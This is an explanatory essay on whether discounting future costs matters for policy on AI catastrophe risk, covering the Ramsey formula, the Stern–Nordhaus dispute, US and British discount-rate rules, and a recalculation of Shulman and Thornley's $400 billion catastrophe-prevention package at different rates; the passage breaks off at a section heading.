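# Does discounting the future matter for AI risk if catastrophe could come within decades?

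## The argument and the terms it depends on

Discounting means giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Governments and economists use it to compare costs and benefits that occur at different times, such as the cost of a sea wall this year and the flood damage it will prevent in 2060. The weight falls by a set percentage, called the discount rate, for each year of delay. Because the reductions compound, a rate of a few per cent removes only a little of the weight over five years but most of it over a century.

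People who worry about catastrophic risks often blame discounting for governments' neglect of them, because prevention costs money now and most of the benefit comes later. One reply is that an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control, could come so soon that no ordinary discount rate would reduce its weight much. If so, the real obstacle to AI policy is doubt about whether the catastrophe will happen at all. Judging this reply takes both arithmetic and moral philosophy, because a discount rate combines several different reasons for caring less about later events.

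### Discount factors

A discount factor is the share of a future amount's value that is left after discounting. At a yearly rate r, an amount t years away has a factor of 1/(1 + r)^t. At 7%, $100 due in ten years has a factor of 0.51 and counts as $51 today. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017) describes the discount factor as how much society should be willing to give up today for one more unit of consumption at the later date.

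The four rates below are all ones that the British or US government has used.

| Years of delay | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Lowering the annual discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the weight of an event ten years away by 1.6. The multiple is 2.6 at twenty years, about 4 at thirty and 120 at a hundred.

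*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a modelling paper, illustrates how much the timing of a catastrophe can affect the decision to accept AI. In its model, a planner discounts at 3% a year and considers accepting an AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year. The planner would accept the AI even if it were certain to wipe out humanity, provided that extinction came at least 196 years later. If the danger of extinction arose at once, the planner would tolerate a probability of no more than 0.28%.

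### Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life

In practice, analysts use discount factors mainly in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money. As Mintz-Woo (2019) describes it in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, they try to list every cost and benefit, multiply each by the discount factor for its date, and add up the results. If the total, called the policy's net present value, is positive, the benefits outweigh the costs.

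Suppose a programme costs $100 million today and prevents $150 million of damage ten years from now. At a 3% discount rate, the prevented damage is worth $112 million today and the programme passes a cost-benefit test. At 7%, it is worth $76 million and the programme fails, so the result depends on the rate. But if the damage had only a 50% chance of occurring, the expected benefit would be $75 million before discounting, and the programme would fail at any rate of zero or more.

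Evaluating policies that save lives requires a dollar value for a life. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $10 million, roughly the figure used in US practice. Because the VSL is a price for small changes in risk, it is awkward to apply it to the death of everyone. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, describes one attempt. Workers' choices imply a value of around $5 million a life, but the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used what people pay to avoid very improbable deaths, and arrived at $50,000 a life and $600 trillion for human extinction. The article objects that Posner's number rests on layers of assumption.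 A hundredfold difference in the value of a life would matter far more than any dispute about discount rates over thirty years, so a fair comparison of how much the discount rate and the risk matter has to hold the VSL fixed.

### Where a discount rate comes from

Economists who derive a discount rate from first principles usually start from a formula that bears the name of Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its output a nation should save:

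r = ρ + ηg

Pure time preference, ρ (often written δ), is the part of the discount rate that gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later. The rest, ηg, is growth discounting, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, η at 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%.

Ramsey included ρ in his equations but disapproved of it. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) groups him with Henry Sidgwick, who held that when a person lives could not affect the value of their happiness, and the economist Roy Harrod, who thought discounting was a polite name for rapacity. But in an earlier after-dinner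 talk, Ramsey had remarked that at compound discount the present value of the world's distant end is "almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, favours the explanation that Ramsey was using a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in his published work.

Greaves adds a puzzle for anyone who favors a positive ρ. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, would be slightly happier in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems plainly better, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one, but with a positive ρ it can count as worse.

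Most replies to Ramsey start from what a zero ρ would require. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, people would have to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers a simple economy where investments return 5% a year. With η at 1 and ρ at 0.1%, the best policy is to save 98% of output. Raising ρ to 3% lowers that to 40%. Raising η also reduces saving, to 67% when ρ is zero and η is 1.5, and some economists prefer to adjust η and leave ρ alone. Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond gave a more technical reply, showing that if the future is endless, some attractive conditions on ranking outcomes cannot all hold unless later generations count for less. Greaves reports that an extremely small positive ρ is enough to satisfy those theorems.

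Other defenders think partiality towards the near future is reasonable in itself. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, discuss Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that a generation may favour the next one much as parents favour their own children. They themselves argue that only people alive now can help people alive now, while people in the future can get help from us and from their contemporaries. If everybody cared equally about everyone they could help, later people would receive more care in total.

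None of these replies determines a value for ρ. Climate economists have used values from zero to about 3%, and according to a Cato Institute article from the winter of 2025–26, the profession is no closer than it was decades ago to agreeing on how to weigh future generations.

Growth discounting is less controversial in principle. If people in 2060 are twice as rich as people today, an extra dollar will do them less good: half as much if η is 1, and a quarter if η is 2. You can estimate your own η by imagining a transfer that takes £40,000 from somebody who has £100,000 and delivers only £10,000 of it to somebody who has £20,000. Greaves calculates that if you think this makes things neither better nor worse, your η is about 1.2. Estimates from British income tax in the late 1990s gave 1.3 to 1.4, and studies of how people buy insurance gave 2 to 4. With growth of 2% a year, that range alone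 moves the discount rate from under 3% to 8%. But this reasoning is about money, and growth need not reduce the value of a life in the same way, since richer people also pay more for safety. If the future is poorer than the present, the growth term becomes negative and later consumption counts for more.

Another reason to discount is that nobody may be around to enjoy the benefit. Even people who reject pure time preference tend to accept discounting for the extinction hazard, the chance per year that humanity ends. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics used 0.1% a year. Greaves points out that this figure, which often appears in tables as Stern's ρ, actually represents the risk of extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, calculates that this annual risk, compounded, leaves humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of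 surviving ten thousand years. The post considers the second number too pessimistic, partly because some dangers do not recur every year. For example, humanity might survive the arrival of superintelligent AI and then face little further risk from it.

Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, allow only background risk into the discount rate, meaning risk that the policy does not change. Mintz-Woo's similar rule is to discount for events that lie outside the model and would make the choice of policy irrelevant if they happened. So an analyst of an AI safety law may discount for the risk of an asteroid strike, but should count any reduction in AI risk among the law's benefits. If the analyst put AI risk in the discount rate instead, a higher estimate of that risk would perversely make preventing it look less valuable.

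### The argument in steps

Much of the early public case for working on AI risk rested on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, including whether future people exist, are a main moral priority. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, thought this a needless detour. Citing a forecast that gave transformative AI even odds of arriving by 2052, Alexander pointed out that anyone under about 50 might die of it. Nobody needs a theory about the year 30,000 to object to that. Matthew Yglesias made much the same point in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. Set out in steps, with discounting added, the argument runs:

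1. An AI catastrophe may come within the next few decades.
2. Most of the loss that the analysis counts would fall on people who are alive now.
3. Ordinary discount rates cut a loss that is a few decades away by only a small multiple.
4. So the choice between ordinary discount rates cannot decide whether the risk deserves action.

Alexander calculates that, with seven billion people alive, a one-in-a-million cut in the chance that everyone dies saves 7,000 lives on average. Saving that many through the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends would cost about $30 million. If the catastrophe is twenty years away, the 7,000 deaths count as 4,700 at a 2% discount rate and 1,800 at 7%. A safety project would then have to cut the risk by about 1.5 in a million at the lower rate, or 3.9 in a million at the higher one, to be as good a use of the $30 million. Economists would call this the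 break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that justifies the cost. It rises by a factor of 2.6 across the whole range of official rates. By comparison, a sceptic who thinks the project is a hundred times less effective would lower the estimated benefit from 7,000 lives to 70.

This argument usually comes with a second claim, that AI policy is blocked by doubt about the probability of catastrophe. Alexander wanted objections to focus on whether there really is a high chance that everyone dies soon, which assumes that this is what people disagree about. Seth Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, reports something similar, based on an impression from conversations rather than a survey. People first say that AI would not kill humans, then turn out not to expect human-level AI in their lifetimes.

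Herd's post also observes that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years out, which complicates step 3. If so, their private discount rates are much higher than official ones. At 20% a year, a loss twenty years away keeps less than 3% of its weight, which makes discounting a possible explanation for neglect again.

Doubt about the date affects both halves of the reply. Someone who expects dangerous AI in sixty years doubts the forecast, and for them the discount rate also matters a great deal. Over sixty years, a 2% annual rate reduces a loss to 0.30 of its value and a 7% rate reduces it to 0.017, a ratio of about 18. The claim that discounting is unimportant therefore holds only for those who already accept that the danger may be near.

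Some indirect evidence suggests that people who worry about AI have not been persuaded by the argument from nearness alone. Sanjay (2023), in *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?*, observes that someone who rejects longtermism or holds a positive ρ ought to be able to worry about AI as much as anyone else. Yet Sanjay's impression was that people who worry about AI tend strongly to be longtermists.

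### When the catastrophe comes and how long the loss lasts

The argument depends on step 2 more than it appears to. If humanity died out in 2040, the people then alive would lose the rest of their lives, and everyone who would have lived afterwards would never exist. The first loss would come soon, so it isn't heavily discounted. But lives in 2300 are discounted by the same amount whether the catastrophe comes in 2040 or in 2140, because they are equally far from us in either case.

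Suppose that each year of human existence contains the same amount of wellbeing, forever. With pure time preference at ρ, the whole future is worth 1/ρ times one year's wellbeing, which is 100 times at 1% and about 33 times at 3%. Raising the rate from 1% to 3% therefore removes two thirds of the loss from a catastrophe, even one that happens tomorrow. At a rate of zero, the loss has no limit. So the rate matters to anybody who counts future generations, however short the AI timeline (the forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability).

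Removing time preference is not enough to make the expected value of the future enormous. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* assumes no time preference and a constant risk of extinction in every century. The expected future is worth only four centuries like the present one if that risk is 20%, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%. The stakes depend heavily on whether risk falls after the dangerous period, and Thorstad doubts that it will fall far or fast enough to make them enormous. Raising the estimated risk in later centuries has the same effect as raising the discount rate, so more pessimism about those centuries makes surviving this one less valuable.

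Beard and Kaczmarek think that time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction. They are right about how extinction ranks against other losses, because 33 years of everybody's wellbeing is still a far bigger loss than most that a government considers. But their point does not apply to how much to spend on preventing it, because a threefold change in the stakes can change that amount.

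The argument is strongest under the present-people view, which counts only the interests of people already alive. Their losses are finite and mostly near. Someone with forty years left to live loses forty years' wellbeing at a zero rate, the equivalent of 23 at 3% and of 13 at 7%, so raising the rate from zero to 7% reduces the loss by a factor of about three. Some writers think this is the right view of AI risk in any case. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* treats the replacement of humanity by AI systems as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now living, but denies that it must weigh as much as the loss of every possible future life. Thorstad also allows that some safety measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

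Using this view to argue for caution has drawbacks. William MacAskill, a philosopher and prominent longtermist, replied to Alexander that people who care only about their own generation may notice how much a well-behaved AI could do for them, judge the danger small by comparison, and want AI development to go faster. MacAskill also warned that if AI progress slowed and the near-term risk looked lower, people persuaded by the near-term case would lose interest.

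No matter which people count, the discount rate and the risk enter the calculation in the same way. The present value of a safety policy's main benefit is the cut in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss and the discount factor. For a loss that falls all at once in 20 years, raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% has the same effect as lowering the estimated cut in risk by about three fifths. Every case can therefore be tested by comparing how much the answer moves when the rate changes with how much it moves when the risk changes, using only changes that informed people would defend.

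## Climate and official cost-benefit rules: where the discount rate has changed policy

The dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus is the best-known case of a discount rate changing a policy recommendation. In October 2006 Stern published a review for the British government that recommended deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had spent decades building models that combine the climate and the economy, replied within weeks. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he argued that Stern's advice depended decisively on a discount rate close to zero.

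### Stern and Nordhaus

Both economists used the Ramsey formula, but they put different numbers into it.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Carbon price per tonne of CO2 | about $85 | under $10 |
| Discount factor at 10 years | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Discount factor at 100 years | 0.25 | 0.005 |

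A dollar of damage a century away counts about 50 times as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's, compared with only 1.5 times as much for damage ten years away. Climate policy is unusually sensitive to the choice of rate because most of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes many decades after its release. Nordhaus estimates that more than half of the damage in Stern's headline estimate falls after the year 2800.

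The two also disagreed about the climate itself. As the Cato Institute article notes, Nordhaus's model produced smaller damages than Stern's. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), a report that sides with Stern, lists the discount rate as only one of the critics' three main complaints, along with how Stern handled risk and how he compared costs with benefits. But Nordhaus also isolated the effect of the discount rate by putting Stern's ρ and η into his own model and leaving the climate science unchanged. The recommended carbon price rose about tenfold, which accounts for most of the gap between him and Stern.

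Pure time preference, the part of the rate that philosophers argue about most, explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The other 2.7 points come from growth discounting, because Nordhaus expected people to get richer faster and gave less weight to extra money for rich people. Beard and Kaczmarek recount that Nordhaus treated η as a measure of dislike of inequality between generations, and gave an example with η at 3. Stern and a co-author replied that anyone who accepted that value should also support enormous transfers from rich to poor today. At that value, taking money from one person and giving it to somebody with a fifth as much would be worthwhile even if more than 99% of it were lost in the transfer.

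Stern's and Nordhaus's approaches differ much less for AI than for climate, because the main loss in an AI catastrophe is lives, and discounting for economic growth need not apply to lives. With only pure time preference (ρ), deaths twenty years away keep 98% of their weight at Stern's rate and 74% at Nordhaus's. Switching from Nordhaus's rate to Stern's would therefore raise the value of preventing those deaths by about a third.

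### The social cost of carbon

In the United States, the dispute affected regulation through the social cost of carbon, the official dollar estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies used it to calculate the benefits of rules on cars, power stations and appliances. The figures below are for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Estimate | 7% | 5% | 3% | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
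|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration, damage in the US only | $1 | | $7 | | | |
| Biden administration, 2021, worldwide damage | | $14 | $51 | $76 | | |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023, worldwide damage, new models | | | | $120 | $190 | $340 |

Only the discount rate changes across each row. In the 2021 row, halving it from 5% to 2.5% multiplies the estimate by more than five. The rate stays the same down each column, while other assumptions change. At 3%, the estimate is seven times higher when it includes damage outside the United States. At 2.5%, newer models of the climate and climate damage raised the estimate by about 60%.

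Between 2021 and 2023, the US government's central estimate of the social cost of carbon rose from $51 to $190 per ton of CO2. Newer models raised it by a factor of about 1.6, and a lower discount rate by a factor of about 2.4. A separate political choice about whose losses to count mattered even more than the discount rate.

In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their analyses unless a statute required it. For most rules, this amounts to setting the cost at zero, whatever the discount rate.

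### The American rules

US agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, sets out how to analyse regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies were supposed to do every calculation twice, at 3% and at 7%. The lower rate represented what households earn on savings, and the higher one what private investment earns before tax.

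In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2%, up from the 1.7% proposed in the draft (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The law firm Bergeson & Campbell noted that the rate would fall gradually for more distant effects, reaching 1.1% for those in the 2160s, and that OMB planned to update the numbers every three years. Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, supported the revision with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

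The new version lasted little more than a year. President Trump's Executive Order 14192, of January 2025, revoked it and restored the 2003 text, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. As of late 2026, agencies therefore again report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%.

The reversal drastically reduces the weight given to a benefit a century away, but a benefit twenty years away loses only 18% of its weight at the lower of the restored rates and about three fifths at the higher. The larger loss would matter to an agency that wanted to regulate against an AI catastrophe in the 2040s, but the regulation would fail a cost-benefit test because of the change only if the case for it were already fairly marginal.

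### The British rules and their allowance for catastrophe

British officials use the Green Book, the Treasury's manual, to judge whether a proposal is worth its cost. Its standard discount rate was 3.5% from 2003 until the autumn of 2026. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued that February, calculates this rate by adding 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, and growth of 2% a year multiplied by an η of 1. The rate falls to 3% after thirty years and 2.5% after seventy-five.

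Under the February guidance, analysts assessing proposals that run beyond fifty years should repeat the calculation without pure time preference. The guidance cites Stern's conclusion that pure time preference is not ethically defensible where a policy irreversibly transfers wealth from the future to the present. Removing it has a modest effect because the other parts of the discount rate remain. A benefit a hundred years away keeps 8% of its weight instead of 5%.

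The Treasury uses a lower rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life. It leaves out the growth term because it holds that an extra year of life is worth no less to richer people. At this rate, lives saved in twenty years count for 0.74 of their value today, compared with 0.50 at the standard rate. Applying it to deaths from an AI catastrophe would remove most of the supposed barrier posed by discounting, without any argument about timelines.

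The Treasury describes the 1% for catastrophic risk as an allowance for unpredictable risks that an appraisal would normally leave out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the proposal, plus a small premium because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. It is ten times Stern's 0.1% for the extinction hazard, though it covers much more than extinction. The UK government has said that a high value implies society should consume more now, since something bad may be coming. That is reasonable when appraising a bypass or a school, but not a programme meant to prevent the disaster.

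In their independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that the allowance mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified quantities. They recommended keeping the 1% for ordinary projects, but only to reflect that their benefits come mainly when the economy is doing well. Adding this 1% to a risk-free rate of 2% gives their standard rate of 3%.

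For projects that work like insurance, the adjustment lowers the discount rate instead of raising it. Pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism deliver little in most years and a great deal in the worst ones, when people are poorer and help is worth more to them. Freeman and Groom recommended subtracting half a percentage point for such projects, which gives a rate of 1.5%. A benefit twenty years away then keeps 74% of its weight instead of 55%. Freeman and Groom also took half a percentage point off the risk-free rate for every project, because the chance of a severe economic shock is a reason for a society to save more.

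Defences against an AI-assisted cyberattack or pandemic would seem to qualify for the insurance rate. Preventing human extinction fits less well, because the argument for the lower rate is that help matters most to people who have become poor, and extinction would leave nobody to help. In a passage about the environment, Freeman and Groom say that irreversible outcomes such as extinction are better handled with "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open until more is known. They would also exclude the largest projects, including any that might change the growth rate of the whole economy, from the standard discounting schedule and analyse them separately in detail. A serious national programme on AI risk could easily be one of those projects.

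They also recommended ending the separate health rate, but this matters less than it sounds because analysts would convert health into money and let its value rise with incomes, by perhaps 2% a year. Discounting at 3.5% while the value rises at 2% is almost the same as discounting at 1.5%.

The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September 2026, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) has included the new approach to discounting since its 28 October update. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also promised to review the rate every five years.

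Cutting the discount rate by half a percentage point has a small effect, even over a long period. When an MP asked how the cut affected the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, the Foreign Office answered, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were unchanged, averaging £101 million a year in today's money. Only their present value had changed. Moving from the old schedule of rates to the one Freeman and Groom recommended would raise the present value of a level annual payment of that size from about £2.9 billion to £3.3 billion, or roughly 15%. For a single benefit twenty years away, the rise is 10%.

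### Which AI decisions face a cost-benefit test

These rates can hold back a policy only if someone has to test the policy against them. In the United States, this requirement applies mainly to regulations written by executive agencies. According to the website PolicyRisk, a federal rule needs an analysis that meets Circular A-4 if its economic impact is at least $100 million a year.

Congress can pass a statute without a cost-benefit analysis. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's effect on the federal budget, not whether its benefits exceed its costs. Congress also needs no such analysis to fund AI safety research, and companies need none to make voluntary commitments, such as the promises on safety testing that seven AI developers gave the White House in July 2023. Much of the American argument about AI safety has been over bills in Congress and the state legislatures, where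 no official discount rate applies.

The British requirement is broader, since departments must follow the Green Book for any proposal involving significant public spending and should use it for regulations too. A ministry that wanted a large AI safety programme would have to set out the programme's costs and benefits and discount them at the official rate.

Officials have published assessments for a few AI measures, including a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. It would have required companies training the largest AI models to report to the department every three months on their plans, security and safety test results. The department estimated the paperwork for the handful of large companies it expected the rule to cover. It defended the rule on national security grounds and put no dollar figure on any catastrophe the reports might help prevent, so there was no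 such benefit to discount. President Biden had already imposed a version of this duty by executive order, which needs no cost-benefit analysis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule never became final.

The European Commission did something similar when it proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. Its impact assessment estimated that meeting the main requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. The Commission described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights rather than quantifying them. It had in mind systems such as software for screening job applicants. The duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the part of the Act closest to worries about catastrophe, were added later, during negotiations with the European Parliament and the member states.

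In both cases, the analysts could have used a discount rate of 1% or 10% and reached the same result about catastrophe, because they had put no monetary value on it. The discount rate could decide climate regulation only after economists had spent decades putting a price on a tonne of carbon. Governments accept no equivalent figure for AI risk.

### Proposals that nobody writes and benefits that nobody counts

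Published assessments are a biased sample because they cover only proposals that got far enough to need one. Officials who know that distant benefits will score badly may never draft the policy. Some evidence suggests that this happens in other fields. Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* reported that the Treasury attributed the British review to a complaint that the rate "unfairly undermines" long-term schemes. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported that ministers wanted the lower rate so that transport and housing projects would be assessed more fairly.

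In the United States, the engineering consultancy Michael Baker International (2026) warned applicants to a federal disaster-resilience programme in an April webinar that the discount rate was back at 7%. Projects would have to show "stronger, more immediate benefits" to count as cost-effective. A town that hears this may drop its flood scheme without applying, and no published assessment will record the decision. AI proposals could be dropped in the same way.

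How much discounting would deter departments from proposing AI safety spending depends on the discount rate and how far away the benefits are. At Britain's 3%, a benefit ten years away keeps 74% of its weight. Departments regularly propose railways and hospitals, whose benefits arrive over thirty years or more, so losing a quarter of the weight seems unlikely to put them off AI safety. At 7%, a benefit twenty years away keeps only 26%, and a deterrent effect is more plausible.

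Discounting may also seem to shrink future benefits more than it does. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a health economist on a committee of NICE, the body that decides which treatments the English health service should fund, says that the rate determines whether a benefit twenty years away gets proper weight or is "practically written off on paper". Such a benefit kept half its value even at the old rate of 3.5%. If people who work with these numbers have that impression, a less experienced official might well assume that a danger in the 2040s is not worth writing up.

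Omitting a benefit from a cost-benefit analysis is a more serious obstacle than discounting it. An agency with no defensible probability for an AI catastrophe may leave it out, which counts the benefit of preventing it as zero. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, analysts who cannot put a value on an important benefit can calculate how large it would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. The Department of Homeland Security did this for counterterrorism rules after 2001, calculating how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to cover its costs. Applied to AI, the method would give the reduction in risk needed for a rule to break even. Officials could then debate whether the rule was likely to achieve that reduction without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. The discount rate would still affect the threshold, as it does in a published analysis of a $400 billion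 package against catastrophes.

Executive Order 14192 makes this harder. It requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one, and to offset the new one's costs. OMB's guidance, *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, describes a running account of costs and cost savings for all qualifying rules. The account omits benefits, so a rule that prevented a catastrophe would appear in it only as a cost. The discount rate affects how costs are counted. At 7%, a one-off compliance cost of $200 million becomes $14 million a year forever, compared with $6 million a year at 3%.

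The British rules have moved in the other direction. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, value for money in the new edition is a balanced judgement that no single headline figure can settle, and decision makers should consider risk, uncertainty and unpriced effects alongside the monetary totals. A British minister who finds the danger credible can therefore approve an AI safety programme even if nobody has quantified its main benefit.

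## A $400 billion package against catastrophe, tested at different discount rates

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if they give no weight to future generations. Shulman was an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy and Thornley a philosopher at Oxford. They assess a large programme against global catastrophes with the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to ordinary safety rules. Their main calculation uses a 7% discount rate, the higher of the two in Circular A-4, and the programme still passes.

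### From a risk estimate to a dollar benefit

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Nothing like that has happened, so they cannot estimate its probability from past frequency. They rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly.

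Both parts of that estimate are questionable for AI. Ord's 10% covers anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, which could include AI systems taking control without killing most people, but Shulman and Thornley treat the full 10% as a risk of mass death. They also acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that their package would lower the risk of catastrophe over the coming decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average across 330 million people. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's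 range, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit shrinks to $646 billion, still well above the package's cost of less than $400 billion.

This calculation doesn't use the 1.85% risk estimate, but the estimate does make the 0.1-point cut look modest, since the package would need to remove only about a twentieth of the estimated risk.

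About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people alive in 2025. Counting only their share reduces the benefit to $517 billion, which still exceeds the package's $400 billion cost. The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. Worldwide, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing 5 billion people would save 5 million lives on average, about 27 times the American figure. As with the social cost of carbon, whose losses are counted matters much more than the discount rate.

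### How little of the money is for AI

The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence, at the level of President Biden's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
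| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

AI accounts for about 3% of the package's itemised cost, and biological threats for 94%. The AI money would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend and on understanding how neural networks work, as well as the design of norms and institutions. It doesn't cover the cost of delaying or restricting AI, which could be far larger.

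Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate how much the AI spending would reduce the risk, but we can use their other inputs to calculate the reduction needed to justify it. At a 7% discount rate over ten years, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove roughly 1/700 of that risk. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the same $10 billion would have to remove about 15% of it, which is much harder to believe of a research programme.

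### Changing the discount rate

The next table shows new calculations from Shulman and Thornley's inputs, not results they published. The break-even figures assume the package costs the full $400 billion.

| Discount rate | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut, ten years away | Break-even risk reduction, ten years away | Longest delay at which a 0.1-point cut pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,270 billion | 0.031 points | no limit |
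| 2% | $1,042 billion | 0.038 points | 58 years |
| 3% | $945 billion | 0.042 points | 39 years |
| 7% | $646 billion | 0.062 points | 17 years |

For a catastrophe ten years away, the package passes at every rate in the table and would still pass at rates up to about 12%. To pass, it must cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points with no discounting and by 0.06 at a 7% rate. I doubt anyone can estimate the effect of a pandemic and AI programme precisely enough to distinguish between those two numbers.

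The discount rate matters more when the package's benefit is closer to its cost. Health researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 for each year of healthy life that a treatment saves. Shulman and Thornley consider that figure outdated because it has not kept up with inflation or incomes since the mid-1990s. At $50,000, the package's benefit would be about $405 billion with no discounting, just above its $400 billion cost, but $301 billion at a 3% discount rate, well below it. At their updated figure of $100,000, the benefit would be $412 billion even at a 7% rate, still above the cost.

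### How soon the catastrophe has to be

The last column of the table shows how far away a catastrophe can be before the package is no longer worth its cost. At a 7% discount rate, a 0.1-point cut in risk justifies $400 billion only if the catastrophe would come within about 17 years, or by 2043 counting from 2026. At 3%, the limit is 39 years, or about 2065.

Between those dates, whether the package is worth its $400 billion cost depends on the discount rate. If the catastrophe is 25 years away, the benefit is $607 billion at 3% and $234 billion at 7%. An American agency has to report results at both rates, so its analysts would tell officials that the same package passes at 3% and fails at 7%. People who expect dangerous AI in the 2050s therefore cannot dismiss discounting as easily as people who expect it in the 2030s.

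These limits are somewhat strict because Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. Paying $40 billion at the end of each year for ten years, rather than everything at the start, raises the limit at 7% from 17 years to 22. Keeping the payments at the start but using the Department of Transportation's central VSL of $11.8 million raises it to 25. On the present-people view, the limit at 7% is tighter, between 10 and 14 years. Delay also reduces the benefit on that view even without discounting, since fewer of the people alive today will still be alive to be saved.

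### The estimated cut in risk

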